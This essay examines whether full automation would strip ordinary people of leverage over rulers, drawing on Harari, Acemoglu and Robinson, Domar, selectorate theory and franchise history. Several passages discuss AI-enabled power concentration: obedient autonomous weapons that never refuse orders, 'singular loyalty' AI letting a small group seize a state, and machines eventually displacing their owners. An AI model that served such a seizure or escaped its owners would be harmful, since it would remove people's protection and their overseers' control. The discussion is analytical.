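# Do people lose protection when rulers no longer need their work or their military service?

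## What is the argument that people are protected because they are needed?

Most governments today provide police, courts, schools, hospitals and pensions, and many also let people vote. For most of the five thousand years since the first states appeared, rulers gave ordinary people much less, and political scientists and economic historians have long argued over what changed. In one group of explanations, rulers came to need productive workers, taxpayers and large armies, and the people who supplied these could ask for something in return. From the mid-2010s, as machine learning improved, several writers drew on this explanation to warn that if machines take over the work and the fighting, rulers will lose much of their reason to look after everyone else.

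The argument resembles Adam Smith's remark that people expect their dinner from the butcher's regard to his own interest, not from his benevolence. A butcher who doesn't care about his customers will still sell meat to those who can pay, but a customer with nothing to offer has to hope that the butcher is kind.

### The argument in steps

Authors word it differently, but the common core is short:

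1. Rulers depend on ordinary people to produce wealth, to fight foreign enemies and to enforce orders at home.
2. This dependence gives people leverage over their rulers.
3. Leverage explains much of the protection that people have.
4. Full automation would remove the dependence.
5. So under full automation protection weakens, unless something replaces the lost leverage.

Protection here means the security, rights and material support that people actually receive from those who hold power over them. It includes a pension paid by a dictator but not a constitutional right that the police ignore. It is broader than the right to vote, and a population can gain or lose one without the other. Leverage is the ability to make a ruler worse off by revolting or by withholding something the ruler needs. Full automation is a hypothetical condition in which machines do nearly all work and fighting more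 cheaply than people can. It does not exist now, and someone can accept the whole argument while doubting that it ever will.

Being needed gives workers leverage over a ruler only if they can stop work together. A ruler may need a million miners without needing the good opinion of any one of them. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an online essay, offers the rough formula that a group has power if and only if it can use violence or withhold work, and can also coordinate. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they lived scattered and mostly could not read. Soviet workers could read and did vital jobs, but on the essay's account censorship and surveillance kept them from acting together. Political scientists call the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power the winning coalition. It may include half an electorate or a few dozen officers, and most workers in a dictatorship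 are outside it.

To fight foreign enemies, rulers have often needed a mass army, a force that draws a large share of the adult population into service, usually by conscription. They need far fewer people to enforce orders at home, but those few have leverage because they can defect, meaning that soldiers or police can refuse to carry out a ruler's orders or change sides. An autonomous weapon, which once activated selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack, spares its commander that risk so long as it works as designed. Keeping a human in the loop, so that a person must approve each use of force, means that someone could still refuse.

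Machines might not take over work, war and policing all at the same time. A state with automated factories and human soldiers would still have to keep its soldiers content, but not necessarily anyone else.

### From Harari to *Gradual Disempowerment*

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the argument to a wide public. In an early version of it, *Death Is Optional* (Harari and Kahneman, 2015), he told the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that twentieth-century medicine reached the masses because every person had value as a soldier and a worker, and that both kinds of value were disappearing. He called this a possibility, not a prophecy, but he said categorically that the age of the masses was over for armies. Russia and Ukraine have mobilised soldiers by the hundred thousand since 2022, so at least his claim about armies was premature.

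In *Homo Deus* (2016), Harari describes three developments that could end the belief in the unique value of every human being. The first is that people lose their economic and military usefulness. *A frightening world of tomorrow* (Cruz, 2019), a newspaper column on the book, quotes its example of a fight between two drones. One cannot fire until a human operator in a distant bunker gives permission, and the other is fully autonomous. Harari implies that the autonomous drone would win. The example gives a motive for premise 4, since a government that would prefer to keep human operators may give them up for fear of losing.

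In *The Post-Human World* (Thompson, 2017), an interview about his book, Harari argues that France, Germany and Japan offered free health care at the end of the nineteenth century chiefly to strengthen their armies and industries. A government that no longer needs healthy masses may lose its motive to help them. Harari's 2018 essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* argues that earlier revolutions came from people who were vital to the economy but lacked political power. He suggests that many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump had political power but feared they were losing their economic value, so they used the vote while it still counted.

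Political economists have also tried to explain why elites ever gave up power. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory, elites resist democracy because it subjects them to policies that poorer people choose, and they give way when they fear those policies less or fear revolt more. Industrialisation reduced the first fear and increased the second. Voters had less to gain from seizing wealth, because a car factory is harder to divide than a landed estate and a manufacturer can threaten to build elsewhere. Owners also profited from an educated workforce. Meanwhile, workers gathered in cities, where they could form crowds and stop production. Full automation would have the opposite effect. Elites would no longer need people's work, so strikes would not hurt them, and machines would put down revolts. Extending the vote would also cost elites more, because a large population living on welfare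 payments would have good reason to vote for more redistribution.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews work in political science, economics and security studies, groups the explanations for democracy, and considers for each whether large-scale automation would strengthen or erode it. The review finds three strands of evidence on why rulers shared power: economic development that narrowed inequality, the need for willing soldiers and for taxes to pay for wars, and the rising value of educated workers. It concludes that automated labour and rising inequality threaten democracy most, and that automated armies and cheaper repression contribute to the threat.

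That ranking is a judgement from reading, not a measurement. Von Knebel notes that such a young form of government provides little data and that many other causes could be at work. The review's doubts about fear of revolt also deserve some caution. It finds little correlation between heavily armed populations and democracy, and cites Libya, where citizens held 15.5 guns per hundred people and still needed NATO air power to bring down Gaddafi. But strikes and crowds hurt rulers even when people have no guns. The review also excludes revolutions and focuses on transitions that rulers led or helped along, so it leaves out the cases where the threat was most real.

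*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the claim from welfare and votes to the whole relation between people and institutions. People steer institutions openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because institutions run on human labour and thought and so have to keep humans functioning. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence may be more important than the open kind, and that people overlook it because it has always been present.

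Their chapter on states applies the idea to taxation, the security forces and the law. A government funded by its citizens' taxes benefits when they are productive. It also recruits its police and soldiers from the population, so it cannot antagonise people too much, and those recruits may refuse an order. Human officials use some discretion whenever they write, interpret and apply laws. AI could take over much of this work, and governments would have reasons to let it, because rivals that automate would gain an advantage, administration might become cheaper, and AI officials would not build power bases of their own. Elections could continue as before but give citizens less and less power.

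Kulveit and colleagues' closest comparison is to the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine use the same comparison to argue that states and firms living on AI output lose the incentive to invest in people, as some oil states have. They call this the "intelligence curse".

These authors are explaining different things. Harari's examples concern health care and welfare, von Knebel's review concerns democracy, and Kulveit and colleagues cover almost everything that institutions do for people. Evidence that conscription won men the vote would support von Knebel's case much more than Harari's, since a ruler can build hospitals for soldiers without holding elections.

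### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 5 can lead to a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak conclusion is that full automation removes one of the things that keep people protected, and how much protection they lose depends on what else sustains it. The strong conclusion is that rulers will abandon or kill the people they no longer need.

Harari moves between them. In a passage that Cruz quotes, he compares society to a train and suggests that elites might do best to uncouple the third-class carriages, whose passengers have become "useless", and speed ahead without them. But in the conversation with Kahneman, he guessed that the problem would be boredom rather than food. In *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from the same book, Harari (2017) also expects that technology will probably make it possible to feed and support people who do nothing. People who are idle but well fed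 have not been abandoned, though they have no means of objecting if the food stops.

Getting from the weak conclusion to the strong one takes at least two more claims. The first is that nothing else protects people, including law, habit, sympathy, religious conviction and quarrels within the elite. The second is that rulers gain something by withdrawing protection. In a very rich automated economy, supporting an ordinary person might cost next to nothing, and a merely indifferent ruler could let that support continue. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems and people would compete for land, energy and raw materials, so the cost of keeping people alive might rise even as other goods became cheap. Killing requires a stronger motive than neglect does, such as fear of the population or a wish for the land it occupies.

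Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, goes furthest towards the strong conclusion, though he labels it a tail risk. His scenario begins when social classes stop depending on each other. Even feudal lords, who specialised in violence, needed peasants to grow their food. Once machines can provide what elites want with less energy than people can, he writes, elites might see no reason for the masses to exist. But that would not in itself give elites a reason to get rid of people, which the argument requires.

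Some writers think the outcome could be milder. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Von Knebel thinks elites might still provide baseline services to consolidate their power, as the Gulf monarchies do now, and that such autocracies could prove the most stable of all because they would have popular support. People living under them would keep the material part of protection but lose the political part.

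### Obedient machines and full employment

The argument holds even if AI obeys its instructions. Harari treats the extermination of humanity by a superintelligent AI as a separate scenario, which he credits to thinkers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Carvalho describes the pressing problem as "Humans vs Humans" and worries about who will control the people who control the AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that no one has to seize power deliberately, because institutions can gradually stop serving human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions.

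Obedient AI can make matters worse. Soldiers have stopped rulers before by refusing to fire on a crowd, and a perfectly obedient weapon would not refuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, counts swarms of fully autonomous weapons and AI-powered mass surveillance among the tools that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens. An AI system with singular loyalty, which obeys one person or small group above law and institutions, might let them seize a state without the soldiers and officials that coups have always required. Some proponents also expect the machines to displace their owners eventually, as in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, but the argument's five steps do not depend on this.

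This argument differs from the familiar worry about lost wages. If a government replaced every lost wage with a generous income, poverty would go away, but people would still have lost their leverage. The loss could be greater because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, people who used to pay for the state would now live on its payments, which would give the state leverage over them.

Strikes could lose their force even if everyone kept a job. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* discusses Alex Imas's forecast that employment will move to the "relational sector", jobs such as therapy, teaching and live performance in which the human element is part of the value. Everyone might have pleasant work, but a general strike by podcasters and fitness instructors would not bring anything to a halt. That example is somewhat selective, because Imas's list also includes nurses, whose strikes are disruptive.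 Under full automation, though, a hospital could presumably replace them with machines.

One objection is that rich countries moved into services long ago and stayed democratic. The essay replies that services make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, but workers in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country, so office workers benefit from the leverage of truck drivers and dock workers. It concedes that this reply is hard to falsify. If the reply is right, democracy could look healthy until machines took over the last vital jobs.

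### The premises most open to dispute

Premise 4, that full automation would remove the dependence, is the most obviously open to doubt. Full automation may never quite arrive, because machines may stay poor at some work that states need. Von Knebel observes that human talent is still a bottleneck in AI development itself. But few people have that talent, so needing it gives a ruler reason to protect only those few. The premise could also fail if cheap autonomous weapons spread to groups outside the state, as some analysts whom von Knebel cites expect. Rulers might then have reason to appease the public again, but everyone would be much less safe.

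Premise 3, that leverage explains much of people's protection, can mean that leverage brought protection about or that leverage keeps it in place. The conclusion follows only from the second reading, because protection that leverage brought about could continue without it. Harari partly concedes this when he tells Thompson that Scandinavian countries might go on providing welfare to people they do not need, because the tradition is so strong there, though he is less hopeful about Nigeria, South Africa and China. Von Knebel's review separates the rise of democracies from their persistence, and the evidence about conscripts and educated workers mostly concerns their rise. The review attributes their persistence more to economic growth, success in war and better use of information. Automation might well erode these advantages over rival states, but they are not leverage in the argument's sense.

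The "unless" in step 5 allows for exceptions. The likeliest one listed in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* is that institutions carry on because every powerful actor prefers order, and the essay offers retired people as the model. Most of them do no paid work and would make poor soldiers, yet the essay calls them the most powerful group in every Western country. Their power comes largely from voting. People who reject premise 3 will call retired people a counterexample, but those who accept it will answer that the vote has force only because workers and soldiers back it.

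## How does being needed give people a hold over their rulers?

Premise 2, that dependence gives people leverage, needs defending because rulers and landlords have often treated worst the people whose work they most needed. Cotton planters in the American South could not run their estates without slaves and paid high prices for them, yet the slaves gained almost nothing from this. Because planters depended on slaves, they had good reason to keep them alive and equally good reason to stop them from escaping.

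A person's value to a ruler is what the ruler gains from their work or service. They have leverage only if they can withhold it, alone or with others, and nobody can easily force them to continue. Value and leverage are easy to confuse in cases like that of a nurse in a rich country today, who is both valuable and free to resign.

### Why masters coerce workers they badly need

Scarcity has sometimes led to workers losing their freedom, even though it should help them bargain for better terms. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explained this with a model of farming. If good land is free and anyone can learn to farm it, a landowner who wants to hire a man must pay him at least what he could make on his own farm. That is roughly everything the worker produces, so the landowner has nothing left over. Landowners who do no work themselves can live off their estates only if land becomes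 scarce, so that workers have nowhere else to go, or if the government forbids workers to leave. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and idle landowners, but not all three at once.

His main case is Russia. Of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595, Moscow spent fifty at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden, and it fought the Crimean Tatars throughout. It could not support enough soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them land and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But peasants were leaving central Russia for better soil along the newly conquered Volga. The labour of those who stayed became extremely valuable, and landowners competed fiercely for it. This competition gave the peasants leverage, but the government ended it by gradually taking away their right to move. The descendants of men who were free before 1550 were serfs a century later.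 The great magnates had favoured free movement, because they could attract peasants with privileges and protection, but Ivan the Terrible and years of civil war had weakened them.

Domar acknowledged that his model cannot predict whether scarce workers will end up as serfs or as prosperous farmers, because it treats the government's decision as given. In England, the Black Death of 1348 killed so many people that land became plentiful and labour scarce, yet serfdom did not come back. Domar suggested that landowners could not agree on what to ask for, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other people's peasants to be free to move.

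Domar also argued that slavery loses its purpose when the population grows until a free worker earns barely enough to live on, because a slave then costs about as much to keep as a free worker costs to hire. Slaves can then be freed, but "they become free provided they stay poor". A ruler whose machines do all the work would similarly have no reason to enslave anyone for their labour. When people lose their economic value, rulers lose one reason to coerce them as well as one reason to care for them, but the people remain just as poor.

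In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) model how a scarcity of workers can lead to either more coercion or less. An employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", their term for anything that makes a job hard to refuse, such as guards, friendly courts and the confiscation of identity papers. A worker who refuses gets ū − g, where ū is what they could earn elsewhere and g is the harm the employer can do to them for refusing. The employer only has to match that amount, so a worker who accepts also ends up with ū − g.

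In an invented example, a runaway serf could earn 10 in a town, and the lord can inflict harm worth 6 on anyone who tries to leave. The lord then has to offer the serf only 4 to keep him, however much he produces. If the estate becomes twice as productive, the serf will probably be worse off, because his effort is worth more to the lord, who therefore has reason to spend more on guns to coerce him. Better opportunities in town help the serf in two ways. They raise what he could earn by leaving (ū), and they reduce coercion, because a serf with a good alternative works less hard in the model, so the lord gains less from coercing him.

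A shortage of workers makes coercion more profitable by raising the price of what they produce, but less profitable by improving their opportunities elsewhere. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion increases when the effect on prices is larger. They think this could explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death but intensified when population fell in the east. Runaway serfs in the west could go to the towns, while eastern towns were fewer and weaker, and western buyers were pushing up the price of eastern grain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider this explanation plausible but do not test it.

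Klein and Ogilvie (2017) tested Domar's theory in *Was Domar Right?*, using a 1757 tax register of the forced labour owed by villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Across 11,349 villages, those with more land per worker owed more forced labour. The effect was modest, grew when they counted the work of the serfs' animals, and levelled off where people were very scarce. They also found signs that Bohemian towns were too weak to offer serfs much of an alternative. All the villages were under one crown, which enforced the landlords' rights and forbade landlords to compete for serfs by demanding less labour. The study therefore shows how landlords treated workers they could already coerce, but it cannot explain where that power came from.

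Coercion also suits some kinds of work better than others. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coerced workers have good reason not to learn skills that are useful only to their master, because he would coerce them harder if they became more productive. They suggest that this is why slavery is common in work that needs mainly effort and rarer in work that needs care or skill. If so, industrial employers who wanted skilled workers had to offer them something, and those workers had leverage partly because force would have made them worse at their jobs.

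### Conceding to avoid a revolt

People who cannot leave may still be able to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, set out a model of what a ruling elite will give up to prevent this. The elite receives a share θ (theta) of the country's income and the citizens receive the rest, 1 − θ. If the citizens revolt and win, they take everything, but the fighting destroys a share μ (mu), which leaves them with 1 − μ. They gain from revolt when 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, which is the same as saying

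θ > μ.

A revolution is more tempting when the country is more unequal and when it would destroy less. If taxing and redistributing money wasted nothing, the elite could prevent a revolution by giving up θ − μ of the country's income.

It is hard to get people to join a revolt because each person who joins runs a risk, while even people who stay at home benefit if it succeeds. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how movements overcome this problem, for example by keeping the spoils for participants. They cite the political scientist Samuel Popkin on Vietnam, where the communists took over villages and gave peasants land and other local benefits in exchange for help, so the peasants did not have to wait until after the revolution for their reward. Acemoglu and Robinson let μ stand loosely for the difficulty of organising as well as for physical destruction. Surveillance that stops people from meeting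 would therefore raise μ even if nothing was destroyed.

The table applies the formula to three cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Elite's share (θ) | Share destroyed (μ) | Citizens' share without a revolt | Citizens' share after a revolt | Least the elite must concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People work and fight | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Machines work, people fight | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
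| Machines work and fight | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |

In this model, when machines take over the work, almost all income goes to the machines' owners. Citizens then have little to lose and much to gain from a revolt, so the elite must concede 70% of national income to prevent one, compared with 15% before. When machines take over the fighting too, a revolt would leave citizens with even less than the 5% they already have, so they don't revolt and the elite concedes nothing. Automating work alone therefore increases the pressure on rulers, while automating force as well removes it. This matters for premise 4, which treats the loss of work and the loss of military service as if they had the same effect on that pressure.

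The elite can also repress, which in the model always succeeds but costs a share κ (kappa) of the elite's income. In both of the first two cases, the elite keeps 0.25 of national income after making the smallest concession that works. In the first case it starts with only 0.40, so it does better by repressing if κ is below about 38 per cent. In the second case it starts with 0.95, so it does better by repressing even if κ is as high as 73 per cent. The extra pressure might therefore well lead to repression rather than concessions.

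Acemoglu and Robinson draw the same conclusion about inequality in general. In very equal countries people have little reason to revolt, and they suggest Singapore as an example. In very unequal countries the elite would lose so much under democracy that it prefers to use force, as elites did in El Salvador, and in South Africa until 1994. Democracy tends to emerge in countries between these extremes. A country where machines did the work and a few people owned the machines would be very unequal. Its rulers would have a strong motive to use force, but whether they could would depend largely on whether soldiers and police obeyed.

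Machines could also make repression cheap without making revolt more destructive. If κ fell to 0.05, the elite in the second case would keep about 90% of national income by repressing and 25% by conceding.

### Why a passing threat brings votes

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a frightened elite gives people the vote, rather than just money, because the threat of revolt usually passes. People can organise a revolt during a lost war, a bad harvest or a depression, but once they go back to work, an elite that still holds power can stop paying them. Everyone knows this, so people have little reason to trust the elite's promises even while they are threatening revolt.

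Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a revolt is possible in one year out of five on average, and that people value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. In the model, payments made only in years when a revolt is possible are then worth 28 per cent of the same payments made every year. In the first case in the table, the citizens need the equivalent of 0.15 of national income every year. To match that by paying only when a revolt is possible, the elite would have to hand over about 0.54 each time, and it has only 0.40. No promise it makes can be enough, so it must either use force or give up control over taxes. Giving people the vote lets them set taxes even in years when they could not revolt.

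Well-organised citizens may be less likely to get the vote, because they can enforce promises without it. If citizens could threaten revolt every other year, for example, the elite could satisfy them with about 0.27 in each dangerous year, which it can afford. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Germany, which had the strongest labour movement in nineteenth-century Europe, built a welfare state under a very limited democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote first and redistributed afterwards. Harari explains the same German welfare by the state's need for strong soldiers and workers. The two explanations are compatible, and we can't tell which motive mattered more just from the fact that the programmes existed. In both explanations, people got material protection without much political power.

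The basic version of the model assumes that nobody can abolish democracy once it exists. Later chapters allow coups, which gives the elite reason to take the vote away whenever it is temporarily strong, especially in unequal countries, where voters impose higher taxes. People may therefore need leverage to keep their protection as well as to win it. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the vote is a stronger commitment than a promise because it is harder to reverse. Automated force could make it much easier to reverse, and rights that people won a century ago would then be little more secure than promises.

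### Strikes, and who can run the machines

Acemoglu and Robinson list strikes in their preface, along with demonstrations and riots, among the threats that force elites to make concessions, but their model reduces all of these to the choice between revolt and peace. Its formula, θ > μ, has no term for strikes, the threat that automating work would weaken most.

In the first case in the table, a general strike that stopped all production for a month would cost the elite a twelfth of its annual income. The strikers would lose a month's income too, but they would not have to revolt, and they could return to work the next day if the elite gave way. In the second case, the machines would keep running and a strike would cost the elite nothing. Citizens would have no useful option between threatening revolution and doing nothing. Strikes also help make revolts possible, because workers who belong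 to a union already know one another and have some practice acting together. People without jobs would have to build such organisations from nothing.

So automated work gives people more to gain from revolt, but it makes revolt harder to organise and takes away the milder threats. The invented figure of 0.70 is best read as an upper estimate of the pressure. The model cannot show whether the real pressure would be higher or lower than today, which depends on how much of workers' present leverage comes from strikes and how much from the fear of something worse.

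In the book, μ also depends on how much of the economy's productive capacity citizens could use after a revolution. Peasants who take over an estate can farm it. But an automated factory might run only with its owner's authorisation, and citizens who seized it would then have equipment they couldn't use, even if no army had defended the factory. If the machines would work for anyone, the citizens could live very well without the old owners, and μ would be low.

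### Few supporters or many

A ruler has to satisfy particular people, such as generals, party bosses and donors, whereas the revolt model treats the elite as a single actor. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, builds a theory of government around this. It distinguishes the winning coalition, whose support the ruler needs, from the "selectorate", the larger group from which the coalition comes. In a democracy the selectorate is roughly the electorate, and the winning coalition is about half of it or less. In a one-party state the selectorate may be the party membership and the coalition a few hundred officials.

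A ruler can reward supporters with private favours, such as cash, contracts and jobs, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler of a million people has 100 million dollars to spend, and that spending it on clean water would give every inhabitant a benefit worth 200 dollars. If the ruler depends on 1,000 supporters, dividing the money among them gives each 100,000 dollars, so they prefer the cash. If the ruler depends on 600,000 supporters, each would get only about 167 dollars, so they prefer the water. The other 400,000 people then get clean water too, even if the ruler does not care about them, because it is impractical to supply only the supporters. In the full theory, rulers provide both private favours and public goods, but the balance moves towards public goods as they depend on more supporters.

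A supporter who backs a rival may be left out of the rival's coalition. If a coalition of 1,000 is drawn from 100,000 party members, each supporter has roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance of a place in the next one. Supporters who are this easy to replace will stay loyal for much less than 100,000 dollars, and the ruler can keep the difference. The ruler needs 1,000 officials, but each has little leverage because 99,000 others would gladly take the job.

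As the coalition that keeps a ruler in power shrinks towards one person, those still in it can expect larger rewards and everyone else gets less. A ruler with 100 million dollars could give ten supporters 10 million each, but one who needs no supporters can keep it all. The ruler may still pay for public goods that he personally enjoys, or for whatever keeps people productive enough to tax, but full automation would remove the reason to tax their work.

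However, the last part of this decline changes little for most people. A ruler who depends on 1,000 people already has no political reason to provide clean water, and if machines reduce that number to thirty, the main losers are the 970 officials the ruler no longer needs. The public loses most when a large coalition becomes a small one, so under this theory, citizens of democracies have more to fear from automation than a dictator's subjects do. But a democracy's coalition is large because of its election rules, which machines do not change by themselves. Someone would first have to use the machines to ignore or cancel an election.

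The theory is hard to test because countries with large winning coalitions are nearly always democracies, which differ from dictatorships in many other ways, including a free press and independent courts. If democracies also provide better schools, it is hard to show that coalition size is the cause.

### Did fear of revolt widen the vote?

Researchers have tested the revolt model more closely, mostly against the history of the franchise, the right to vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued from the nineteenth-century history of countries including Britain, France, Germany and Sweden that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Extending it was expensive for elites, since taxation and redistribution rose afterwards, and in most cases inequality, which had been growing with industry, began to fall. Von Knebel repeats a remark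 attributed to the British prime minister Earl Grey that his electoral reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

Such remarks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reformer trying to persuade a reluctant House of Lords has good reason to warn of revolution whether or not he expects one. The sequence of events is also hard to interpret, since talk of reform may cause unrest at home as well as result from it.

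Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, dealt with this problem by using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government would have felt, since a reform in one country is unlikely to have caused a revolution in another. In two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, they found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after such revolutions. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a summary of this work, gives the example of 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

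An earlier version of *Workers of the world, unite!* also reported little support for modernisation theory, the view that countries become democratic as they grow richer and better educated. This counts against the idea that workers won the vote simply by becoming more valuable. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars prompted reform, which suggests that military service gave people leverage too.

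Reform may follow a revolution abroad for reasons other than fear. News from Paris could have inspired reformers in Copenhagen as much as it alarmed the king, and a bad harvest or a financial crisis could have shaken several countries in the same year. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck looked at local evidence from the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers burned hayricks and smashed machinery in 1830 and 1831. They counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the numbers with the results of the 1831 general election, in which reform of Parliament was the main issue. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform. The same news about France reached voters across England, so foreign ideas alone do not easily explain why those close to the riots voted differently.

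Many of the machines the labourers smashed were threshing machines, which had taken their winter work. Farmers needed these men less than before, yet the men still frightened voters into supporting reform, much as in the second case in the table. But they did not get what the table would suggest. The courts had nineteen rioters hanged and sent several hundred to Australia. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and a new Poor Law in 1834 made relief for the poor harsher. The riots led the elite to share power with people it feared less than the rioters.

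Women, about half the adult population, seem to have gained the vote largely without threatening revolt. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of voting rights around the world, finds that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, but that women's suffrage seems to have come from electoral calculation. Once poorer men had the vote and parties of their own, those parties considered whether women's votes would help them win. Supporters of premise 3 can fairly reply that the parties were competing inside a system that poorer men had forced open. But if so, institutions, once they exist, can extend rights to people who have little leverage of their own.

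Together, these studies are stronger evidence than the gun-ownership figures that made von Knebel doubt the importance of revolt. They measure whether elites had reason to be afraid, which is what the theory is about. But they focus on the vote and provide much less evidence about pensions, policing or physical safety.

### Elites with reasons of their own

Some political economists think that elites extended the vote for their own benefit and would have done so without the threat of revolt. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that when few people can vote, a politician can win by offering jobs and contracts to a bare majority of them, while the rest of the elite pays for favours it doesn't receive. When many more people can vote, each favour becomes too small to win anyone over, so politicians have to compete by offering public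 goods. A majority of the elite may prefer that, even if it means sharing power with poorer people.

They apply this to Britain, where fast-growing industrial cities badly needed sewers and clean water, and local spending on them grew as the vote widened. As in selectorate theory, more voters mean more public goods, but here the elite chooses to enlarge the electorate because it wants those goods. This account fits the harsh Poor Law of 1834 better than the revolt model does, since a government buying off the poor would hardly have cut their relief two years after reform. It fits the Swing riots less well, because it doesn't explain why voters near the riots would have cared more about reform. Both accounts may be partly right, since fear of unrest may have settled the dispute within an elite already divided over reform.

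Victorian elites wanted sewers partly because they lived near the poor and caught the same diseases. That motive might not survive full automation. A rich owner of machines who employed nobody might live far from everyone else and pay for clean water only at home.

Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), also place the conflict within the upper classes. In their account, the push for representative government comes from merchants, manufacturers and others who have grown rich but have no say in government. They fear the ruler, who can seize their property, more than the poor, who might tax it. Inequality from new industrial fortunes should therefore encourage democracy, while inequality in land, which keeps power with an old elite, should hinder it. Ansell and Samuels treat the poor more like bystanders who benefit from a quarrel among the rich, whereas in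 Acemoglu and Robinson's model the elite extends the vote in response to a threat from the poor.

If they are right, much of modern political protection never depended on ordinary people being needed, so automation would not directly remove it. The number of people who owned the machines would matter most. If there were many owners outside the ruling circle, they would have strong reasons to want courts and a parliament that could restrain the government. But they would have less reason than nineteenth-century manufacturers had to share these institutions with everyone else, because the new voters would live on state payments instead of wages.

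## Did military service win people political rights?

Aristotle thought that who governed a city depended largely on who fought for it. Horses were expensive, so cities that relied on cavalry tended to be run by a few rich men. Heavy infantrymen had to buy their own armour, and cities that relied on them gave a say to men with moderate property. Even poor men could serve as light troops or rowers, and cities that relied on them leaned towards democracy. In the *Politics*, he credits the strength of Athenian democracy partly to the poor men who rowed the fleet to victory over Persia at Salamis in 480 BC.

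The rowers later defended that democracy when a group of rich Athenians seized the government in 411 BC, while the fleet was at Samos. The crews refused to recognise the new rulers, and Athens was a full democracy again within about a year. Many foreigners who lived in Athens also rowed, but they did not get the vote. NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy* estimates that only about 12 per cent of the population had full political rights.

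In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the share of the whole population that a state uses for military purposes. He expected societies with a higher ratio to be more equal, because a ruler who needs many fighters has to reward many people.

Two of his cases are China in the Warring States period, from about 480 to 221 BC, and the early Roman Republic. In China, armies of peasant infantry replaced nobles in chariots. The state of Qin gave commoners land and rank for killing enemy soldiers, but it did not give them a vote. In Rome, according to the traditional story, the common people marched out of the city in 494 BC, when Rome needed them as soldiers, and returned only after the aristocrats let them elect their own officials. The surviving accounts were written centuries later, so the details are doubtful.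 Still, the two cases suggest that a high ratio brings soldiers some reward but does not determine what it is. If the Roman story is roughly true, the soldiers gained a political voice because they withheld their service together.

John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth extend the argument to the present in *Forged Through Fire* (2016). In their account, medieval kings relied on heavy cavalry and had little military use for peasants, so power stayed with the aristocracy. Gunpowder made large infantries necessary, and elites had to concede some rights to the people who served in them. The Claremont Review of Books quotes them as writing that governments desperate for manpower "may be forced to pay more attention to the common man".

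In passages quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* (2017), Ferejohn and Rosenbluth limit this effect of war to a "Goldilocks zone" of countries that already had a working administration and fought wars that were horrendous but survivable with full mobilisation. They also think war no longer makes countries more democratic.

### Large numbers or a skilled class

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online post from 2026, similarly argues that gunpowder shifted the advantage from the armoured knight to mass manpower, and that democracy followed. One commenter replies that untrained peasants have little power because they are easy to replace, and that democracy appears when the best soldiers are a well-trained class of middling property owners. On this view, such a class is too large for a ruler to consult without a vote, and rich and educated enough to organise. The commenter's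 example is the heavy infantry of Athens. Another commenter points instead to the city's rowers, who were poorer but also skilled.

A third commenter asks why democracy did not arrive by 1500, when pikemen, archers and guns had already ended the dominance of cavalry. One possible answer is that a king could depend on infantry without depending on most of his subjects. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers the army sizes of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. In the war years of the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, these states had on average less than 2 per cent of their population under arms. They recruited mostly poor men, and some hired many foreigners. Sweden appears to have mobilised 19 per cent of its population in 1632, but much of that army was foreign.

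The figures do not show whether the number of soldiers or their ability to organise mattered more, because both increased together. Until late in the nineteenth century, men with money could usually avoid conscription, often by paying a substitute. When armies became much larger, states began to conscript the middle classes as well, which brought in more men who knew how to organise.

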